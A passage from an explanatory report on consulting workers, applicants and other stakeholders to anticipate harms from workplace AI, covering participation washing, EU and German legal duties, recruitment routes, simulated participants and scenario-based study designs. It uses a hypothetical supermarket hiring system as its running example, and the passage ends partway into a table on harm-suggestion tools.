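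Kallina and colleagues conclude that commercial interests are the main reason for involving stakeholders, but the survey alone doesn't establish this. They count "understanding stakeholders' concerns" as a traditional commercial motive, but a developer could also choose that answer because they care about the people concerned. The interviews support the commercial explanation better, though 80% of the interviewees is only eight people. The survey participants were a convenience sample, 99 of them from a paid online panel, and were mostly men in the United Kingdom, so the percentages can't be generalized to the whole industry. Kallina and colleagues think their participants were more interested in stakeholder involvement than most, so ordinary practice may be worse.

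### Participation washing

A company that has tested its interface with 20 users can truthfully say that it involved stakeholders. Critics call it participation washing when an organisation uses such a claim to suggest that people had influence they did not have. In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) warned the field against this practice and distinguished three forms of participation.

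In participation as work, people help to make or run AI, often without pay or even without knowing it. They label pictures, for example, or solve the picture puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. In participation as consultation, designers ask people for their views in short projects. Participation as justice is a long-term partnership that benefits both sides, which Sloane and colleagues consider hard to achieve in a company. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) points out that this progression matches Arnstein's ladder.

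Sloane and colleagues do not reject consultation, but they say that organisers have to design it for its setting and check that they are getting the right information from the right people. They also describe how, where cities legally require a participation workshop before they approve a building project, the workshop can become a performance in which the experts ignore what people tell them. An employer that must consult its staff about an AI system could ignore them in the same way.

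In *Power to the People?*, Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022) trace the practice to British colonial rule in Africa in the 1920s. Under the Dual Mandate, the colonial government ruled through local chiefs and existing structures of authority. Local people had to obey colonial rules, but because their own leaders enforced those rules, the government could present its rule as legitimate and participatory.

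The comparison with colonial rule is useful only for showing that involving respected local people can make a decision look legitimate when they had no power to refuse it. Hospital management could use the presence of three popular nurses on a panel in the same way. Unlike people under colonial rule, though, nurses can usually stay away from a workshop.

Birhane and colleagues also describe a milder case. In the 1970s and 1980s, large American companies invited users to help design office technology because this improved the products and saved time and money. Consumers benefited from the better products, but the users who helped were very unlikely to gain any power. Many of the practitioners Kallina and colleagues surveyed seem to involve users in the same way, which is participation washing only if they claim to be doing more.

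### When limited consultation is enough

Some researchers defend limited participation. One, who admitted to spending two hours on it, told Delgado and colleagues that it was "better than nothing" and that getting closer to the goal was a win even if they didn't reach it.

This is a good argument when the aim is to find harms. The ladder measures how much power people have, and people with very little power may still know things the organisers don't.

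Arnstein herself describes a case in Denver where consultation alone corrected a mistake in a plan. Planners on the Model Cities programme saw that local shopkeepers charged poor residents high prices, and assumed the residents needed lessons in how to shop. The residents explained that the shopkeepers also gave credit and advice, and were often the only people in the neighbourhood who would cash a welfare or salary cheque. The planners dropped the lessons and agreed with the residents to set up credit institutions instead.

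It worked partly because the planners wanted a useful programme, and the residents' information helped them design one. The argument for limited consultation is strongest in cases like this, where the harm is a mistake that the organisation also wants to avoid. A hospital does not want software that schedules a nurse for a ward she isn't qualified to work on, and will probably fix the problem once a nurse points it out.

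The argument is much weaker when the organisation benefits from what harms people. If the scheduling software saves money by calling nurses in at short notice, management may keep the feature even if the nurses describe the harm perfectly. One practitioner told Kallina and colleagues about finding significant risks to a vulnerable group. The practitioner said management cared only about the company's reputation and would act "when it's bad press and it's gonna affect our numbers". Preventing the harm that consultation had revealed would have taken pressure from elsewhere.

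Delgado and colleagues add that some participation may be worse than none. It can exploit the people who take part, strengthen existing inequalities among them, or displace something better. The last risk is considerable in workplaces. If the hospital uses its workshop as a reason not to negotiate with staff representatives, the nurses would have been better off without the workshop.

A limited consultation is defensible if it leaves people's other rights untouched, the organisers are honest about how little it can decide, and someone who can act on the answers has agreed to respond to them. Where the interests of staff and employer conflict, it also helps if the researchers are free to publish their findings without the employer's approval. The employer could still refuse to change anything, but it couldn't claim to be unaware of the findings.

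### What the law requires in Europe

Employers' legal duties towards workers vary in strength. A duty to inform requires an employer to tell workers what it is going to do. A duty to consult also requires it to hear their views, though it may then decide against them. If the employer needs consent, it cannot go ahead until the other side agrees or someone with the authority to do so settles the dispute.

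Under Article 26(7) of the EU's AI Act, an employer must tell affected workers and their representatives that they will be subject to a high-risk AI system before putting it into service or using it at the workplace. The article does not require the employer to ask what workers think. High-risk uses at work include recruitment, decisions about promotion and dismissal, monitoring performance, and allocating tasks based on a person's behaviour or traits. The amendments of July 2026 left the article unchanged.

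Article 27 of the Act requires certain organisations to assess, before they first use a high-risk system, how it may affect people's fundamental rights. They must name the groups it is likely to affect and the specific harms those groups may suffer, and plan what they will do if the harms occur. This assessment has a similar purpose to a study of anticipated harms, but the organisation can do it without talking to anyone. The Act's recitals, which explain its aims but create no duties, suggest involving representatives of the affected groups where appropriate.

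The duty in Article 27 applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and users of certain systems for credit scoring and for life and health insurance. It would normally cover a hospital if its scheduling software is high-risk, but generally not a warehouse company that monitors its staff. ECNL's *AI Omnibus*, a civil society organisation's commentary, reports that some in industry wanted to abolish the assessments Article 27 requires during the 2026 negotiations. Lawmakers kept them, but organisations may now refer to or copy the relevant parts of an existing data protection assessment.

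As of December 2026, neither article applies. Both belong to the rules for high-risk systems, which the amended *Article 113* delays from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act. Employment is one of these uses, as the law firm Garrigues notes. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, one reason for the delay was that the technical standards for these systems were not ready.

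The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, requires an organisation to carry out a data protection impact assessment if its use of personal data is likely to create a high risk for people. Under Article 35(9), the organisation must also seek the views of those people or their representatives, but only "where appropriate" and subject to the protection of commercial or public interests and security. An organisation may be able to use these exceptions to avoid consulting, and one that does consult remains free to disagree with the answers.

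Germany's Works Constitution Act contains all three kinds of duty. It applies in private companies where employees have elected a works council, which represents them to the employer. Under section 90, the employer must inform the council in good time about planned work procedures, explicitly including the use of AI. The employer must also discuss the effects on employees with the council early enough for its suggestions and concerns to influence the plan.

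Section 87 of the same law requires the employer to get the works council's consent before introducing technology intended to monitor employees' behaviour or performance, and the courts have long applied this to technology that is capable of such monitoring, whatever its purpose. The council also has a say in how working hours are distributed over the week, so the imagined hospital would probably need its agreement on two grounds. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee makes a binding decision. The council therefore has no absolute veto, but the employer can't overrule it alone, which puts this arrangement on the partnership rung of Arnstein's ladder.

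Individual employees may find it hard to refuse their employer, but the council can withhold consent on behalf of everyone. Section 80 also entitles it to bring in an expert when it has to assess an AI system. In the hospital, the council could insist on two consecutive days off before agreeing to the software, while nurses in a hospital without a works council could only ask for them.

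## Choosing whom to ask

A works council represents a company's current employees, but hiring software mostly affects outside applicants, most of whom it helps to reject. Rejected applicants usually have no representative, so a company that wants to know what harm they expect has to work out who they are and how to reach them.

### Listing the stakeholders

Suppose a supermarket chain plans to buy software that ranks applicants for shop jobs. Applicants upload a CV and fill in an online questionnaire, and the software compares them with people the chain hired in the past. Store managers see the ranking and invite whoever is at the top. A research team could list the stakeholders in five steps:

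1. Follow the system from the data it learns from to the last consequence of its output. Here that runs from old personnel records to an applicant's rejection, and on to a shop that is one cashier short.
2. Write down who decides on the system, who builds it, who operates it, whom it judges, and whom it touches without their using it.
3. Ask someone from each group who else the system affects, add the answers to the list, and repeat until nobody names a new group.
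4. Split any group whose members face different risks.
5. Mark the groups that have the most to lose and the fewest other ways of being heard. Record which groups the study will leave out, and why.

For the supermarket, the second and third steps might produce this list:

| Question | Groups that come to mind first | Groups that are easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides on it? | Executives, the personnel director, lawyers | Staff representatives, regulators |
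| Who builds it? | The vendor's engineers and designers | Former staff whose records train the software |
| Who operates it? | Recruiters | Store managers, helpdesk staff who answer applicants' complaints |
| Whom does it judge? | Applicants | People who give up halfway through the questionnaire, staff seeking promotion |
| Whom does it touch without their using it? | Often nobody | Shop staff who cover unfilled shifts, job-centre advisers, people who don't apply because they have no computer |

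A product team tends to miss the people in the last two rows because it rarely deals with them. The practitioners Kallina and colleagues surveyed seldom involved people who don't use their systems.

Former staff are easy to miss for another reason. They have no contact with the software, although it was trained on their records. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025) defines secondary stakeholders as people who influence AI systems and are influenced by them, but have only an indirect relationship with them. Its examples include the moderators who closed more than 8,000 Reddit forums to the public in protest at the company's data deals with AI firms. A cashier who left the supermarket in 2019 may not know that her record now helps to define a promising applicant. If her manager gave her a poor rating after a long illness, she can tell interviewers about the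 illness, which the vendor can't see in the training data.

The list could go on almost indefinitely. Ajmani and colleagues ask whether everyone is a stakeholder once AI systems are open to the public, and they report the criticism that very broad definitions of a stakeholder can neglect marginalised people. The fourth and fifth steps are meant to prevent that neglect. A blind applicant may be unable to complete the questionnaire, and a man who spent six years caring for his mother may rank low because few past hires had such a gap in their CVs. A student looking for a Saturday job may have neither problem, so a team that treats applicants as one group could interview three students and believe it had covered all applicants.

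### Why to include people who don't use the system

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) examines who was harmed in 499 publicly reported incidents. The researchers took the reports from the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository and kept those in which generative AI was at fault. For each incident, two researchers recorded up to two harmed groups, up to two kinds of harm and every cause they could identify.

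They counted a system's users and developers as interacting stakeholders. Everyone who did not directly and intentionally interact with it was a non-interacting stakeholder, whether an individual, an organisation, a community or society as a whole. The overwhelming majority of incidents harmed non-interacting stakeholders. Harms to autonomy, the most common category, affected people or organisations other than the user in all but one case. Only damage to reputation tended to affect people interacting with the system.

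The most common cause was malicious use, in 198 incidents. For example, fraudsters imitated executives' voices to steal from companies, and people made pornographic images of others without their knowledge. A developer who interviewed only users of such a tool would probably not have heard from the victims, and some of those users would have been the ones causing the harm.

This finding doesn't carry over directly to hiring software, since a supermarket ranking CVs is not trying to defraud anyone. Li and colleagues also cite an earlier analysis by Velázquez and others of 639 incidents involving AI of all kinds. It found the opposite, that the vast majority harmed the person directly interacting with the system. Li and colleagues think generative AI causes harm differently from older systems, but some of the difference could also come from how each team sorted its cases. For example, an applicant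 who uploads a CV without knowing that software will rank it interacts with the software directly but not intentionally, so two careful researchers could classify the same rejection differently.

The databases also tend to miss harms that build up slowly and uses of AI that people conceal at work, because they record single events that became public. This matters for hiring, where a rejected applicant typically gets a standard email and learns too little to report anything. The incidents therefore can't show how often AI harms non-users, but they do show that some kinds of harm fall almost entirely on non-users, which is reason enough to include non-users among the people to ask.

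One of these harms could affect the supermarket's own staff. Li and colleagues added a category for AI-generated material that swamps places meant for human work, such as magazines' submission pages and job application portals. If applicants use chatbots to write hundreds of near-identical applications, the non-users harmed are the recruiters who have to read them.

### How to reach them

Each way of finding participants makes some people easy to reach and leaves others out.

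| Route | Whom it reaches | Whom it tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Employer's staff lists | Current staff, including managers | Applicants, former staff, agency workers, and anyone afraid that the employer will find out what they said |
| Unions | Staff who know how technology affects working conditions | Non-members, and whole occupations that have no union |
| Community groups | People who distrust companies or universities but trust the group | People who belong to no group |
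| Paid panels and professional recruiters | Workers and applicants, independently of any employer | People with little free time or poor internet access, and those who never sign up for research |
| Personal contacts | People who would ignore a stranger's email | People whose lives don't overlap with the researchers' |

*AI and Job Quality* (Bell, 2022), a study of workers who already used AI, discusses three of these routes. Workers recruited through a professional recruiter can take part independently of their employer, but they may speak less frankly without its permission. An employer can give that permission, but researchers must then make sure nobody feels obliged to join. Union members often know a lot about workplace technology, which can make them untypical of their colleagues, and employers may watch active members more closely. Bell decided against recruiting through unions, partly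 because the sample might be untypical and partly because the occupations she wanted to study in poorer countries had few or no unions.

The supermarket would need several ways to reach people. It could contact store managers through its staff list and ask job centres or charities to put it in touch with people who never applied. It already has the addresses of rejected applicants, but anyone who hopes to apply again has a reason to be polite to the company. An outside team that keeps participants' names from the company would probably get more honest answers.

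*RelAItionship Building* (Kim, Balloli and colleagues, 2025) examined how AI researchers recruited participants in 37 projects that had involved people in designing or developing AI. Twenty-two projects recruited through organisations, 17 through media, websites or online platforms, ten through personal networks and six at events; a project could use more than one route. Some teams used loudspeaker announcements, notices at bus stops and in bicycle shops, and door-to-door visits.

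Twenty-four of the projects involved people who would use the AI system, and 23 involved people who supplied or labelled its data. Only 14 involved people about whom the system would make decisions, partly because some projects, such as one that identified animals in photographs, made no decisions about people. But some teams left out people their system would affect. One team building a tool for hospital staff did not recruit patients, who were harder to involve and were less directly connected to the tool.

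Kim and colleagues also interviewed five researchers about how they found their partners and participants. All five relied heavily on personal networks, although they wanted to include a wide range of people. Contacting strangers often failed. One interviewee described a colleague who emailed dozens of local nonprofits without starting any collaborations. Another said that an unexpected offer of payment can look like "weird marketing research", and that some communities distrust researchers because of what their university has done there. This interviewee still contacted strangers, because otherwise "you're just talking to the same people with the same interests".

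One researcher regretted leaving out a whole group. Including it would have meant getting past obstacles such as ethics approval, which could have added years to the project, but the researcher thought that even a small, biased sample would have been better than none. This is usually true for a study of anticipated harms, because even one affected person, such as a rejected applicant, may describe a harm that nobody else has thought of.

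The counts describe only these 37 projects, which Kim and colleagues chose for their variety. They drew their five interviewees from a list of ten researchers they already knew of, and they acknowledge that their networks influenced the selection. The finding about the importance of personal networks therefore rests partly on interviews with people they found through their own networks. Only 17 of the 37 projects had documented how they recruited every group, so readers can't fully judge who had a chance to take part in the other 20.

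### Frontline workers on three continents

Office workers are easier to recruit than most because they have work email addresses and can join a video call during the day. For example, Kawakami and colleagues interviewed only information workers. Reaching other workers takes more effort. In Bell's study for the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit organisation, 78 people in three regions kept diaries about AI in their jobs between November 2021 and March 2022, and 47 of them also gave interviews.

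| Region | Job | Kept a diary | Also interviewed | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Customer service agents | 20 | 11 | Professional recruiter |
| Sub-Saharan Africa (one country) | Data annotators, who label images and videos used to train AI | 41 | 28 | Employer |
| United States | Warehouse workers | 17 | 8 | Professional recruiter |

Participants could answer the diary questions in text, voice or video whenever it suited them, which helps people who work nights. The team paid all of them an amount that was high relative to their usual wages but not so high that they would feel pressured to join.

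At the African site, where the employer introduced the team to workers, the team took further precautions. The company forwarded the invitation to workers' personal email addresses, and the workers took part in their own time on their own devices. The company also agreed in writing that it would receive only general themes. Because the participants were colleagues, the team avoided appearing to favour anyone by offering an interview to everyone who had finished the diary. It interviewed people with supervisory duties separately.

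These precautions made it safer to speak, but the company still chose whom to invite. It picked annotators who had experience with its new labelling software and whose job included testing it. They did not have their colleagues' strict targets. A strong majority preferred working with the software, although correcting its mistakes could take longer than doing the task by hand. Colleagues with client deadlines might have liked it less.

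Call-centre agents in India and warehouse workers in America described effects that a study of office staff would probably have missed. The agents worked with software that monitored their tone of voice and prompted them to speak more slowly or quietly. Some employers treated these prompts as suggestions, while others expected agents to follow them almost every time. In the warehouses, robots that brought goods to the workers could save them 10 or 20 miles of walking a day. Some workers missed the exercise, and others worried about injuries from repeating the same movements.

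Since all of them already used AI at work, they mostly described harms that had already happened. But Bell argues that these harms repeat or extend those of earlier technologies, and that companies should therefore be able to anticipate them. If she is right, a team studying a system that doesn't exist yet should look for people who have worked with something similar. For example, a warehouse worker whose handheld scanner times every task can probably tell the team a lot about the next monitoring system.

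Even this study left out large groups. Bell concentrated on AI that workers could observe in their jobs, which excluded hiring software. She also notes that 60% of the world's workers are in the informal sector, where few people work with AI directly but AI can still change their terms of trade. Some farmers now get take-it-or-leave-it offers from companies that use AI to decide which crops to order, including crops the farmers have never seen grown. These farmers don't use the software, and staff lists and online panels are unlikely to reach them, though a community organisation might. Bell's account of the problem draws on the experience of the Self Employed Women's Association, which works with women farmers in India.

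### When someone else answers for them

Finding rejected applicants or farmers is slow and expensive, so teams are tempted to use stand-ins, often the company's own user-experience staff, who study how people use a product. Staff who have tested the product only with recruiters may know very well how recruiters misread a ranking, but they are guessing about applicants as much as anyone else at the company. If the staff have interviewed applicants, the team should read the interview notes rather than rely on what the staff remember.

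Outside experts know different things from affected people. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions in several anonymous rounds and can revise their answers after seeing everyone else's ratings and reasons. From September to November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries rated how vulnerable seven types of actor were to each of 24 kinds of AI risk, and how responsible each actor was for dealing with it, on scales from 1 to 5.

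The experts judged AI users and affected stakeholders (members of the public, consumers and employees subject to AI decisions) to be the most vulnerable, with median ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. For most risks, they rated affected stakeholders' responsibility at only 2 or 3, while they mostly gave 4 or 5 to developers of general-purpose AI and to governance bodies such as governments and regulators.

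However, members of the public could join the panel only if they had at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions on AI governance and risk. Most panellists came from Europe or North America (79%), and most were men (68%). The ratings also treat affected stakeholders as one group, so the supermarket can't use them to decide whether to worry more about applicants or shop staff. Saeri and colleagues found that the experts agreed far more often about who was extremely vulnerable (81% of such ratings reached consensus) than about who was moderately vulnerable (14%).

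Experts are most useful for harms that the people affected can't see. A rejected applicant knows only about their own rejection, while a statistician with access to thousands of applications could find that the software ranks people with foreign qualifications lower. The team should ask the statistician about that pattern and the applicants about how a rejection affects them.

The newest stand-ins are language models. A team can tell a model to answer as a 58-year-old woman who has just lost out on a supermarket job, and get 50 such interviews in an afternoon. *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks* (Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia, 2026) describes a more elaborate version for companion chatbots. It starts with developers, designers, decision-makers, end users and regulators. A language model takes on each role and lists who else the system affects or who influences it. The program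 merges roles that are nearly the same and repeats the question until no new ones appear or it reaches a set limit. This automates the third step of the procedure above.

Zhou and colleagues then simulated a stakeholder for each role, which generated risks and passed them to others in a network. When they gave priority to roles that link otherwise separate groups, five experts rated the top-ranked risks as more novel. One example, generated by a simulated parent, was relying on a chatbot so heavily that it hinders social development.

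To test the method, the researchers compared the output of their own system and two simpler ones with 244 risks that 45 AI practitioners had named in workshops. Only 108 of the practitioners' risks (44%) matched anything the systems produced. The researchers based their evaluation on these matches, so the novelty ratings are weak evidence of whether the simulation can find harms that people overlook. The practitioners were also highly educated and mostly worked or studied in AI-related fields, so the test doesn't show how fully the simulation can reproduce what a lonely teenager or a worried parent would say.

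There is more direct evidence that models represent social groups poorly. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, tested four models in studies with 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities. Models may misportray a group because much of their training text about it comes from outsiders. They flatten a group when their answers vary less than real members' answers, likely because training rewards models for producing probable text. Prompting a model to answer as a member of a group also encourages answers that attribute everything the person thinks to that identity.

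Flattening is especially damaging when looking for possible harms, because finding them often depends on unusual answers. Fifty simulated 58-year-olds might all complain of age discrimination. A real 58-year-old might say that she at first preferred the software to the store manager, who had turned her down twice in person. She changed her mind when the software asked for the exact dates of jobs she had held in the 1980s.

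Wang and colleagues argue that these problems come from how developers train models, so newer models trained in the same way would have them too. Today's models are far more capable than the ones they tested and may do better, but even a much better model can't provide information that nobody has written down, such as how one store manager treats people who apply twice.

For *'Simulacrum of Stories'* (2024), Kapania, Agnew and colleagues interviewed 19 qualitative researchers who tried a tool for questioning simulated participants. The researchers were surprised by how closely the first answers resembled real people's, but after several exchanges found that the answers lacked depth and context. They also objected that simulation removes people's ability to consent or refuse to take part. A real participant can tell the interviewer that a question is wrong, withdraw afterwards or complain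 about how the company used their answers.

These objections are much weaker when a team uses a model only to prepare a study, for example to list possible stakeholders. The team loses only a few minutes on a stakeholder who turns out not to matter, and it can go and find anyone on the list whom everyone had forgotten. Zhou and colleagues recommend this use. They found that human teams named more risks when they started from the simulation's list than from the practitioners', but they warn organisations not to present the simulation's output to auditors or regulators as evidence from stakeholders. The supermarket could use a model to list who else its hiring software affects and try out its interview questions on a simulated applicant. If the list included job-centre advisers, the supermarket would then phone a job centre to speak to some.

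## Describing a system that nobody has used yet

Suppose the supermarket phones a job centre and asks an adviser what harm its hiring software could do. She has never seen the software, so she can only judge the system she imagines from the description. If the caller says that "AI will help us choose staff", she may picture a chatbot that interviews people. Her worries will then be about chatbots, and the supermarket will learn little about the harms of software that ranks CVs.

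Leaving one fact out of a description can change people's answers. In *AHA!*, Buçinca, Pham and colleagues (2023) asked people to complete vignettes, short written scenarios about AI systems that make mistakes. In pilot tests, when some vignettes left out what would happen after the system made its prediction, participants described ways to misuse the system rather than the harm that its mistakes could cause. The researchers added the missing step. For example, they wrote that software that looks for toxic language in employees' emails would notify the employee's manager.

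### What each format fixes and leaves open

A research team can describe a future system in at least six ways.

| Format | What it fixes | What it leaves open | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain description | What data goes in, what comes out and who sees it | What using the system would be like | People fill the gaps differently, or can't think of anything |
| Storyboard | A character, a problem and an ending | Often technical details, such as accuracy | People react to the plot |
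| Vignette | One event, such as a wrongful rejection, and often the participant's role in it | The consequences | People consider only that event |
| Participant's own scenario | The topic, and perhaps the main character and the date | Almost everything else | The story depends on functions the system won't have |
| Past incident | What happened elsewhere, and to whom | Whether it could happen here | One dramatic case crowds out ordinary harms |
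| Working prototype | What the screen shows and how the software responds | Effects that take months to appear | People criticise the buttons and not the purpose |

The more details a format fixes, the easier it is to compare participants' answers, because they are all judging nearly the same thing. But participants also have less room to raise something the team hasn't thought of. For instance, everyone who saw the four storyboards by Kawakami and colleagues had to start from a story that ended well.

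Prototypes are best for finding misunderstandings, such as the misread uncertainty ranges in the nurse-scheduling prototype. They are less useful for finding harms that depend on other people or develop over time. An applicant can try the supermarket's questionnaire in 20 minutes but won't learn what it is like to fail it at 12 branches in a row.

### A neutral description and a slanted one

Most studies need a plain description even if they also use another format. The supermarket could write this one (the details are invented):

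> When you apply for a job in one of our shops, you upload a CV and answer an online questionnaire, which takes about 20 minutes. Software compares your CV and answers with the records of people we hired between 2018 and 2025, then places you in a ranking. The store manager sees the ranking and decides whom to interview. Managers may interview people from anywhere on the list, but we expect them to start at the top.

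Its marketing department might prefer this version:

> Looking for work can be slow and unfair. Our smart new assistant gives every applicant the same fair chance. After a short questionnaire, it draws on what we have learned from our most successful colleagues to help busy managers find the right person faster. A human always makes the final decision.

The second version describes the same software but implies that the ranking is fair, so an applicant who suspects otherwise has to contradict the company. The phrase "most successful colleagues" hides that the software learns from everyone the chain hired, including people whose managers rated them unfairly. "A human always makes the final decision" is true, but it suggests that a manager will read every application, a promise that is not in the first version.

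A description can also be slanted towards harm. "An algorithm will reject you before anyone has read your CV" might be accurate for many applicants, but it prompts participants to name that harm. To check for both kinds of slant, the team can show its draft to the vendor and a staff representative and revise it until both accept it as accurate.

The description above is worded neutrally, but it leaves out how often the software ranks good applicants low, whether applicants can ask for a review and how long the company keeps their data. Including these details in the description would suggest three worries to people who hadn't thought of them. The team can instead put them on a sheet for the interviewer, who gives the same answer to everyone who asks and notes who asked. "The company hasn't decided" is an acceptable answer. After the open questions, the interviewer can share the rest of the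 sheet with everyone and ask whether it changes anything.

### Does a story help people think of more harms?

*Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared people who had read stories about an AI system with people who hadn't. The study randomly divided 45 participants into three groups of 15. All participants attended a short tutorial and then wrote down at least two good and two bad ways an AI system could be used.

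One group went straight from the tutorial to the writing task. Another first read two short stories, one with a good outcome and one with a bad one, about a health product such as always-on audio monitoring for older people with dementia. The third group explored such stories through a discussion of about 15 minutes between characters played by a language model, which participants could join. The researchers then sorted the harms using a version of Shelby and colleagues' taxonomy.

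| | No stories | Stories only | Stories and discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms counted | 62 | 69 | 68 |
| Types of harm, out of 17 | 7 | 10 | 17 |
| Share in the three commonest types | 79% | 61% | 43% |
| Shannon entropy | 2.33 | 2.93 | 3.70 |
| Length of session | 30–45 min | 40–50 min | 45–55 min |

Zhao and colleagues say that the group without stories focused on privacy and wellbeing, which they put at 79.1% of responses. That figure also includes the loss of a service or benefit. Privacy and wellbeing alone made up 34 of the 62 harms, or 55%.

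Shannon entropy measures how evenly the harms are spread across types. If *p* is the share of harms that belong to one type, the entropy is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over all types. It is zero when every harm belongs to the same type and rises as the harms spread out. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally common types that would have the same entropy. That number is about 5 for the group without stories, 8 for the readers and 13 for the group that also had the discussion.

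The differences are large, but the stories may not account for all of them. The discussion group also spent more time on the task and got hints from the software about risks such as bias and misuse. Only this group covered all 17 types of harm, but 17 seems to be just the number of types that participants named. The researchers' longer list includes types that no participant mentioned, such as environmental harms. Seven of the 17 types came up only in the discussion group, and three of those appeared in only one answer each. The two people who sorted the harms agreed only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.44, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so another pair might have sorted those answers differently.

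A broader list of harms isn't necessarily more accurate. Zhao and colleagues write that they measured breadth and do not claim that all the harms are equally plausible. Nobody compared the answers with harms that patients had experienced. The discussion group named only six more harms than the group without stories, so it mostly named rarer types in place of common ones. Mentions of privacy fell from 14 to 8, and mentions of health and wellbeing from 20 to 11. For a product that listens to people with dementia all day, privacy may well be the main problem, so the narrower list could be the better guide.

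Some of the extra breadth had little to do with the products. Zhao and colleagues quote several answers from participants who had stories, including one about a recruiting system biased against women and another about pornographic deepfakes. Both harms are real, but neither concerns a health product.

The stories may also have suggested harms to the participants. A language model wrote them from scenarios, and in their instructions for those scenarios the researchers asked for unfair or stereotyped predictions, especially about race, gender or social background, and for cases where the AI ignores someone's culture. Nobody in the group without stories named the erasure of a social group as a harm, while participants in each of the other groups named it four times. Those who read the stories might have learned to look for such harms themselves, or they might have repeated what they had just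 read.

The sample is also too narrow to settle this. The participants were interested in AI ethics or had taken courses in it, most had technical backgrounds, and two-thirds were men. People who already know the usual list of AI risks may respond to stories differently from patients or carers. Still, one participant reported that they "could not think of [risks] really" until the story drew attention to them, and a researcher who offers no help would hear of no risks from someone like that.

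### Letting participants write the story

Participants can also write the story themselves. In *Anticipating Impacts*, Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023) asked people in EU countries to write a story of about 300 words on how generative AI could harm the news environment. The story had to be set five years in the future in the society where they lived, and it needed characters with goals and a plot that led to some impact.

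The researchers recruited 52 news consumers, 52 content producers and 52 technology developers, and they report on 119 respondents. Each participant wrote about a main character from their own group, so developers had to imagine what a developer might do, something they know more about than news consumers do.

Asking people for a story is useful because the writer has to explain how the harm happens. Asked directly, an applicant to the supermarket might say that the questionnaire is "unfair to parents", but in a story she might describe a mother who fills it in on her phone while her son is in the bath, breaks off twice and gets a low score for concentration. The supermarket could then check whether the software times people's answers.

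Scenario writing is less open than it looks. The participants first read about generative AI's capabilities and weaknesses, including inaccuracy and bias, and were then asked only for negative impacts. The best 10% of stories, judged partly on creativity, earned a £2 bonus, which may have encouraged people to pass over an obvious harm in favour of an unusual one. Writing a scenario also takes more effort than answering a question, and people who write with difficulty may need to tell their story aloud.

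Kieslich and colleagues developed a taxonomy from the stories, with 50 types of impact in ten themes: autonomy, education, labour, legal rights, media quality, politics, security, social cohesion, trustworthiness and wellbeing. Surveys and tools that suggest harms both rely on a fixed list, and they can draw on a taxonomy like this one, which came from people's own accounts.

Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024), in *Simulating Policy Impacts*, used the taxonomy to check the range of scenarios a language model would generate. They asked GPT-4 for ten scenarios on each theme without telling it the types. Only the trustworthiness scenarios covered every type in their theme. For wellbeing, nine of the ten dealt with mental harm, two with addiction, two with reputation and none with physical harm.

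The researchers then asked GPT-4 for scenarios for each of the 50 types by name. After checking whether the scenarios represented the intended impact, they still discarded those for 11 types. The comparison favours people, though, because the taxonomy contains only impacts that participants had written about. The count would leave out any other impact that GPT-4 produced.

The model dates from early 2024, so its specific gaps are out of date, but the check is worth repeating with a newer model. A team considering model-written scenarios can generate 50, sort them by type and see whether half describe the same harm. If they do, participants who read a few of them will probably name that harm more often, whether or not it matters most to them.

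### Asking about misuse, failure and doing without

A survey can broaden people's answers without showing them any harms, by asking about several situations in turn. Mun, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Particip-AI*, took 295 people in the United States through this sequence:

1. Participants read about "Tech-X", which resembled the generative AI of the time, and "Tech-X 10", a much stronger version five to ten years in the future. They said whether each should exist and listed tasks it could do.
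2. They chose the task that they thought the technology would change most.
3. They described the benefits of using it for that task, the harm it could do if people misused it and the harm it could do if it failed or worked badly. Each time, they also said who would be most affected and how strongly.
4. They imagined that nobody ever used the technology for the task, and described the harms and benefits of that.
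5. They decided whether anyone should develop this use of the technology, and said how confident they were and whether others would agree.

The same people gave different answers about misuse and about failure, even for the same task. Physical effects such as injury came up in 17% of answers about misuse and 30% of answers about failure. Safety and security risks came up in 22% of misuse answers and 8% of failure answers, and manipulation in 13% and 1%. Asking only what could go wrong might have missed much of this, because people tend to pick one meaning of the question and answer that.

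Neither question naturally prompts people to mention harm from a system that works as its owner intends. Some of these harms came up when participants described the benefits of not developing the technology. They most often mentioned less dependence on technology (26%), learning skills and knowledge (21%) and job security (18%). These answers imply that a successful system could make people more dependent on technology, less skilled and less secure in their jobs.

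Asking people what harm could come from not developing a system helps test the assumption that doing nothing is safe. The supermarket's applicants, for example, might say that store managers favour their friends' children and that a ranking could hardly be worse. About 17% of the participants saw no harm in doing without the technology, and some others may have found the harm hard to imagine.

In the end, 83% wanted someone to develop the use they had chosen. In a statistical model, this decision was more closely related to how harmful they thought it would be *not* to develop the use than to how harmful they thought it would be to develop it. This doesn't show that being asked about the harms of not developing it changed anyone's mind. Mun and colleagues note that the answers about not developing generally reflected people's attitudes to AI as a whole. Of those who opposed their chosen use,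 55% had already said that Tech-X should not exist, compared with 14% of all participants.

An employer also can't use the 83% to predict how its staff would vote, because these participants picked a use themselves, often one that would help them in daily life, and nobody was about to impose it on them. The sequence of questions transfers to a workplace more easily than the results do. The supermarket would replace Tech-X with its own neutral description of the software, skip the step in which people choose a task, and ask directly what happens if the software does exactly what the company wants.

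### Tools that suggest harms

Researchers have also built software that suggests to developers what harms their system could cause. The three tools below work differently, and their tests measured different things.

| Tool | Test material | People | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
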